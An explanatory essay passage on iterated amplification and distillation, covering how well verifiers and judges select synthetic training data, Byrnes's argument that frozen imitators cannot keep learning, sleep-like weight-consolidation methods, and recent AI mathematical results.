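Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, show that stricter checking can raise the error when training changes only some of a model's weights, partly because fewer examples survive. They also find that some randomness in the answers is useful. If the right answer is 10 and a model always outputs 8, the checker has nothing better to choose, but varied answers will sometimes land near 10. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that a checker with a narrow view can remove so much variety that it causes the collapse it was meant to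 prevent.

Correcting the model depends on judging its answers better than it produces them. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right. A judge that keeps 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones leaves a set that is 63% right. If the judge can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the set stays 30% right, and training on it gives the model no new information about which answers are right.

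Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, work out how good the judge must be in a simple case with two possible answers and unlimited data. If the judge keeps a right answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ, the student becomes perfectly accurate as long as the share of wrong answers before judging is below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

At this point, half of the answers kept are wrong. For the judge above, the point is 80%. Beyond it, the student learns the opposite of the truth. Yi and colleagues note that the analysis treats wrong answers as random noise, which makes the problem easier than one in which errors follow a pattern.

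Feng and colleagues also measured the gap between producing good answers and selecting them, using a network that had learned to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. Its first answer was accurate to within 1% for 20.2% of problems. When it generated 50 candidates for each problem, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of problems, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%.

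People can usually check an eigenvalue, a route or a proof more easily than they can find one. But a more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge. Feng and colleagues found that Llama-3 was worse than Llama-2 at selecting Llama-2's news summaries for training.

Teachers in distillation have the same weakness. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared right and wrong attempts by student models at the same question. The teachers' scores favoured the wrong attempt on 22 to 39% of mathematics questions. On a set of hard knowledge questions, a 32-billion-parameter teacher favoured the wrong attempt 66% of the time and an eight-billion-parameter teacher 60% of the time, both worse than chance.

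Amplification might widen the gap between judging and producing, because several copies can examine an answer in different ways before H′ accepts it. For example, each copy could estimate a different cost in a transport plan, and they could then check whether the estimates add up to the plan's total. This helps only if the smaller judgements are easier than the original one and the copies don't all miss the same errors.

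### When nothing can settle the answer

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks work best. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. If they are right, iterated amplification will be tested hardest on the tasks Christiano and colleagues intended it for.

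Part of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. But the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

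The agents failed even though the AI reviewers they used to assess their drafts found many of the faults that human experts later raised. Over dozens of revisions, these reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and carrying on with the same approach. Good judgement therefore isn't enough to improve a model that can't produce anything better for the judge to choose.

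Models also seem to be weaker judges when answers are hard to check. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review report on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's researchers also judged that none of the new AI evaluations the models designed were useful.

This evidence supports the claim that a gap exists more than the claim that it is growing. Two research papers are too few to establish a trend. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Most of the work came from a single model, Claude Opus 4.8, though a second model failed in similar ways on one of the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

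A task that can't be checked automatically may still contain questions that have outside answers. Nobody can check automatically which of two transport plans is better, but H′ can split off the cost estimate and compare it with the bills for similar lines, or compare the passenger forecast with ticket sales. These comparisons stop some errors from reaching the level above. H would still have to judge whether to choose a cheaper line or one that serves more people.

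## Does the learner keep improving once the copying stops?

When a new tram line opens, the city's planners learn from ticket sales how wrong their forecast was, and they will probably do better next time. If the forecast came from a distilled network whose training had ended, the sales would not change the network. To improve its next forecast, someone would have to include the sales figures in the prompt or train the network again.

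*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a 2026 essay, defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. People do this without trying. Someone who has compiled the sum of 1, 2 and 3 goes on to compile other sums, and drivers get better after their last lesson. Some developers update networks already in use. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has retrained the assistant's model on users' sessions as often as every five hours. But a network that only imitates has no way to keep improving on its own, unless it can pick up the teacher's way of learning as well as the teacher's skill.

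### Copying a player's skill or its learning

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that the learner can't keep improving once the copying stops, at least in practice. His example is a network that learns to play the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning. It starts with random weights and improves over a million steps as the results of its play change those weights. A transformer then trains on a record of this process, learning to predict the first network's next move. Finally, the transformer's designers freeze its weights and have it play the move it predicts is most likely at each step.

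The copy may play as well as the original did at the end of the record. But if both play another ten million moves, Byrnes expects the original to find strategies it had never used before and the copy to find none. The copy reproduces only what the learner could do when the record ended. To imitate learning, it would also have to reproduce how the learner changes.

He argues that the original improves because its weights change, and each change depends on the weights left by the previous one. The copy's weights are fixed, so it would have to work out the effect of those changes in its activations, the temporary values a network computes as it reads its input. In effect, it would have to run another network, including that network's weights and update rule, through millions of sequential updates, but a forward pass has only a fixed number of layers. Better records of the original's play don't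 help, because training can only find the closest match among the computations a forward pass can do.

Byrnes argues that a language model with fixed weights could not imitate a person spending years on a field that nobody had written about. He accepts that it can imitate a little learning, equivalent to a small number of weight updates. It might therefore imitate the person as they are today, or after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics that its training data already covers. He also accepts that an ideal predictor, one that could consider every possible program, would discover the learning algorithm and go on improving, but no real computer could run such a predictor.

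How much learning fits into fixed weights depends on how much the learner has to remember. One person who replied to Byrnes had trained a small recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each step to the next, to imitate a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best. A common version of such a program picks the machine with the highest value of

x̄ + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of turns so far, x̄ is the machine's average payout and n is how often the program has tried it. After 50 turns, a machine with an average of 0.6 over 40 tries scores 1.04, and one with an average of 0.5 over 10 tries scores 1.38, so the program gives the less familiar machine another chance. The network trained on games of 50 turns and went on learning properly up to turn 100. But this program remembers only two numbers per machine. The Breakout player's memory is its entire set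 of weights.

Larger demonstrations are harder to interpret. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues reported that a transformer could learn from records of other programs' learning and then improve at new tasks with its weights fixed. Byrnes suspects that such networks mostly pick up good strategies from the later parts of the records, as someone might finish a game quickly after watching a friend solve it. He proposes ending the records well before the programs reach their best performance and checking whether the network outperforms everything in them. That would be a fair test, and he knows of no study in which a network has passed it.

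### A textbook on an unknown subject

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to language models in a thought experiment. Developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can read while it answers. He predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions the books don't settle directly, or develop the subject further.

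This is difficult because the ideas build on one another. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line, so a reader can't understand the definition without knowing what a matrix does to a vector. A person would spend weeks on the early chapters and be familiar with matrices by the time she got to eigenvectors. The model would read the eigenvector chapter with the same weights it had on page one, so it would have to work everything out from the beginning in each pass.

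Nobody has run this experiment. In the closest study, *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a five-billion-parameter model on 88 billion tokens, using only material up to Grade 5, the last year of American elementary school. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the model answered that it was "a cat with two faces". Giving it three worked examples of each type of problem, or written explanations, did not raise its score on mathematics problems from higher grades, though the examples helped slightly with elementary ones.

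This is what Byrnes would predict, but another result from Li and colleagues fits his account less well. They also changed the model's weights, first by training it on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning. The model improved only modestly on the harder problems, and by the same amount whether the reinforcement learning used elementary questions or questions from all grades. A model of the same size with unrestricted early training gained much more. So a moderate amount of weight training did little better than three examples in context, and what the model already knew mattered more than whether the new material went into its weights or its context. Three examples are much less material than a textbook, however, and the researchers add that learning from context may be weaker at this size than in the largest models.

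Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, found slightly more learning from context. Their 13-billion-parameter model was trained on text from before 1931, so it should have known nothing about digital computers. They showed it some Python functions and asked it to write others, with 100 tries at each, and it solved a few. In one case it saw a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. Larger models of this kind slowly get better at the task, which gives some hope that scale will overcome the problem, but adapting an example still falls far short of learning a subject.

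### Can notes replace new weights?

Several people replied to Byrnes that a model doesn't have to understand a textbook in one pass, because it can write notes and read them later. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it could write an explanation suited to its own way of reading, and later passes could start from there. Writing also lets the model take more sequential steps than a single pass allows. Reinforcement learning could reward notes that prove useful and teach the model to try another explanation when one doesn't help.

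Byrnes answers that notes are just more textbook material. The model reads them with unchanged weights, and if no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a reader with no linear algebra, adding text can't solve the problem. If a mathematician sent her notes back to her younger self, they would save little work, because her younger self would still need weeks to absorb them.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a good enough explanation exists, and the answer probably varies with the subject. GPT-6 Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 from its own notes and reasoning without any change to its weights, so such explanations clearly exist for games with a few rules. A field with hundreds of interlocking concepts is much harder. Byrnes's critics concede that current models are poor at this kind of learning and that relying on notes might be very inefficient, but they argue that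 people's progress in mathematics was inefficient too.

### When the loop does the learning

A model's developers could also let it learn something in context, have it write training examples that use what it learned, and train the next version on them. Byrnes doesn't say this must fail, but he argues that the learner would then be the whole loop, including the program that gathers the data and updates the weights, with the imitating network as one part. Someone else made a similar point about commercial chatbots, that a line of successive models learns from how people received the earlier ones even if each model is frozen.

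This is only a small problem for iterated amplification, because the method is designed to update X's weights in every round. Nobody expects a frozen X to get from fifth powers to tenth powers by itself.

One of Byrnes's own examples, AlphaZero, supports the design. He calls this successor to AlphaGo Zero, which also plays chess, a clear case of genuine continual learning. Yet its network, like the one in expert iteration, learns largely by copying the moves its own search favored. Copying can therefore be part of a loop that keeps improving, though iterated amplification often has nothing like a game result to correct it.

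His argument applies more directly to H′, the network that imitates the person. If the person spends a year coordinating copies of X, they will get better at it, and may come up with ways of splitting questions that don't appear in the early transcripts. An H′ frozen after the first month would stay at the level the person had reached by then. Training H′ throughout the run, as Christiano and colleagues did, lets it follow the person's progress, but only until the person leaves, after which it keeps imitating them as they were at that point.

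One of Byrnes's critics suggests also imitating how a person improves. Researchers would write down a family of learning algorithms with adjustable settings, then use imitation to find the settings that make an algorithm behave and learn like a particular person. Byrnes agrees that this could work in principle, but asks why anyone would then need a more elaborate scheme when they could run a million copies of the person at a hundred times normal speed. The critic replies that an imitation may not stay faithful over a simulated thousand years, which no real person has lived through, and that running many copies for short periods would be safer but less capable. Iterated amplification uses short periods and relies on training between rounds to make up for the lost capability. The critic's suggestion also requires a family of algorithms that includes human learning, and nobody knows how to write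 one down.

Byrnes also believes that a closed system of language models can't invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights, so he expects open-ended self-distillation to fail. If he is right, this is a more serious problem. The copies are frozen during each round of amplification, so a tree can use only concepts that X already has or that someone can explain within a question. If no tree produces a new concept, training can't pass one on, however many rounds there are.

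But the way ideas in linear algebra depend on one another also suggests how a loop might get round this. Suppose that in one round the tree can explain matrix multiplication, at great length, and answer questions about it. After training, X can multiply matrices directly, so in the next round eigenvectors are one step away instead of several. A frozen tree would then need to take only one small conceptual step per round. H could supply the step when the copies can't find it, though this would take more of H's time. It is still unknown whether the copies can take such steps alone, and the school mathematics results show that a moderate amount of training doesn't always make new material usable.

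The loop also has to keep running, because X stops improving when the last round ends. Developers could add rounds based on users' questions, but they would have to test every new version. A frozen X will miss whatever happens after its training, but its developers can at least examine the same network people will use.

### Turning a day's experience into weights

In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy whether lasting learning might emerge if training rewarded models for remembering across sessions. Karpathy doubted it, because a model always starts again from the same point when its context is empty. He compared a person's waking day to a growing context window, which sleep somehow distills into the brain. He said language models had no equivalent phase in which they went over what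 had happened and trained it into their weights.

A model stores far less detail per token in its weights than in its context. Patel estimated that the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model hold about 0.07 bits for each token of its training data. While it reads, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy likened knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of a book read a year ago. A sleep-like phase must therefore include selecting what to keep as well as where to store it.

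Researchers have since built several versions of such a phase. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), a program reviews an assistant's conversations each night, writes training examples from them, and uses these to train a LoRA adapter, leaving the model's original weights unchanged. This preserved 80.4% of the knowledge in the conversations. The usual method, which summarizes old conversations and later summarizes the summaries, kept 36.8% after three cycles. If the rate of loss is constant, each cycle loses about 28% of what remains, and ten cycles would leave under 4%.

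*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, an early version of which became public a month before Karpathy spoke. Parts of the network change quickly and other parts slowly. During "sleep", the network distills what the fast parts have learned into newly activated weights in the slower parts, which limits forgetting. It then "dreams" by writing practice material for itself and training on it, with reinforcement learning to improve the material.

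One test of the method used questions about passages that the model had read earlier but could no longer see. The original model, which had never seen the passages, answered 31.9% correctly. Training on the passages without dreaming, in which the model writes its own practice material, raised this to 33.4%, and the full method reached 48.9%. Removing only the dreaming from the full method lowered the score to 35.7%, so most of the gain came from dreaming. In another test, the model learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages missing from its training data. A model that relied on context alone lost most of its progress when the second language followed the first. The version with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

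Other methods skip the night's training. A hypernetwork is a network whose output is a set of weights for another network. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), it reads a document c and produces an adjustment to the weights θ of a language model in a single pass:

θ_c = θ + H_φ(c)

H_φ is the hypernetwork, and φ is its weights. During training, two versions of the model answer questions about many documents. The teacher has the relevant document in its context, while the student has only the adjusted weights. Training changes φ to bring the student's answers closer to the teacher's.

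This is distillation with most of the imitation gap removed. In the earlier example, a hypernetwork could read the clinic's website and write the clinic's opening days into X's weights. *Internalizer* (2026) extends the idea to very large models, with a hypernetwork that developers can move from one model to another using few resources. In *vSFT* (2026), a supervisor's spoken or written feedback changes an agent's weights while the agent works, which resembles coaching more than reading.

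The student's understanding still comes from the teacher's. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) also uses a frozen model with the document in its context as the teacher. If that model cannot understand a chapter on eigenvectors, a student that copies it perfectly will not understand the chapter either. To get further, the student would have to become the teacher for the next chapter, so that each chapter prepared it for the one after. Iterated amplification uses the same remedy, and in both cases the learner is the whole loop of repeated teaching and training.

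*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a more direct approach by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, in which a language model adjusts its own weights. Downes thinks people may come to see it as a major turning point. The researchers gave models damaged versions of themselves to repair, and larger models did this better. That is impressive, but repairing a known ability is easier to specify than acquiring a new one.

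Karpathy's remark is therefore out of date as a description of research, but it still fits most products, whose developers store memories as text instead of updating the weights. Experiments with the new methods mainly show that models can absorb facts and, to some extent, languages. None of these experiments tests whether a model can master a body of unfamiliar concepts and then extend it.

### New proofs and new concepts

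In the discussion of his argument, Byrnes cited mathematics as evidence, saying that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, for all their achievements, had not come up with useful new ways of framing problems. Those achievements have since grown a great deal. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers.

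Byrnes's claim was about concepts. He had not predicted that AI would fail to prove famous theorems, and he had warned readers not to conclude from his argument that language models are unintelligent. Still, mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years with the concepts they had. If the proof contains an important new concept, his remark about mathematics no longer holds. If it contains none, enough work with familiar ideas can solve even the most famous problem in the field, and a shortage of new concepts is less of a handicap than his argument suggests.

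It is hard to tell which is true because people can't read the proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians could look for definitions in the Lean code that make other theorems easier to prove. They could also give those definitions to a model trained before the proof appeared, keep its weights fixed, and see whether it can use them. This test would be close to the linear algebra experiment.

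Claude's side also had Lean to check whether each step was valid. When someone suggested that a system built around such a checker might show models learning in a closed loop, Byrnes objected that people had developed mathematics long before proof checkers existed. His objection matters for iterated amplification, which is meant for questions with no checker. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis were checked, a later model could use the result without understanding why it is true, but no equivalent check exists for a good way of thinking about transport plans.
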